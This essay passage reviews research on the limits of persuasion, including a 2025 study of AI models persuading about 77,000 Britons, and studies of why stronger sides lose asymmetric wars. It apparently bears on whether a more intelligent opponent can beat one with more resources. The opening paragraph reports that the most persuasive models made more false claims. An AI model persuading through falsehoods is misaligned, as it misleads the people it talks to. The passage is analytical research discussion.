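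Later results make a fixed limit less likely. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, which suggests they had not been at the limit before it. Better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

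None of these experiments included a second persuader arguing the other side in the same conversation, as an election campaign or a courtroom would. An audience can also stop listening. The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary people, even when paid to persuade, are not near the limit of persuasion. It is much weaker evidence about skilled professionals or about decisions that matter a great deal to the person making them.

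### Unequal wars

War has the fewest rules of any contest whose results researchers have counted. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) collected about 200 wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its armed forces by its population. He halved the stronger side's figure, because that side usually had commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. A country with 3.2 times as many soldiers and 3.2 times as many people as its opponent would just qualify.

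The stronger side won about 71% of the wars, but its share fell steadily.

| Period | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 20% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 35% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% | 55% |

If the wars were spread evenly over the four periods, luck would typically shift each figure by five to seven percentage points. The fall from 88% to 45% is much too large to be luck, but the last row is not enough to show that the weaker side had become the favourite.

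Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, aims to wear down the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when one fought directly and the other indirectly. A guerrilla force that avoids battle can win by surviving until the stronger army withdraws.

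The strategy figures depend heavily on how researchers coded each war. A single strategy label per side is a poor fit for a war like Vietnam, where guerrilla attacks and large conventional battles happened at the same time. The person choosing the label also knows who won, which may influence the choice. The winner is also hard to decide when an army wins every battle but its government later gives up the territory.

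The sample of wars also leaves out the many weak states and peoples that give in without fighting. Those that do fight are more likely to have some reason to expect success, such as difficult terrain or a foreign ally. The true advantage of strength is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, also found that governments won much less often in the twentieth century, using a separate dataset of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They attribute much of the change to mechanised armies, which they argue left the stronger side short of information. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and bring their own supplies have less contact with local people, so they learn less about who the insurgents are.

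*War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan, 2007) instead emphasizes the stronger side's aims. An army can seize territory by force alone, but it needs people's cooperation to change how they behave or whom they obey. Strong states lose more often when their aims depend on cooperation, because the other side can keep refusing and accept losses that the stronger side is unwilling to match.

All these counts compare material strength, not skill. Arreguín-Toft's figures show that a side with far more soldiers and people can lose, but not whether the winners were cleverer, more determined or better supplied by allies. The stronger side won most of the wars, which supports titotal's claim that resources matter, but the figures don't show how large an advantage in resources would be enough to beat a more intelligent opponent.
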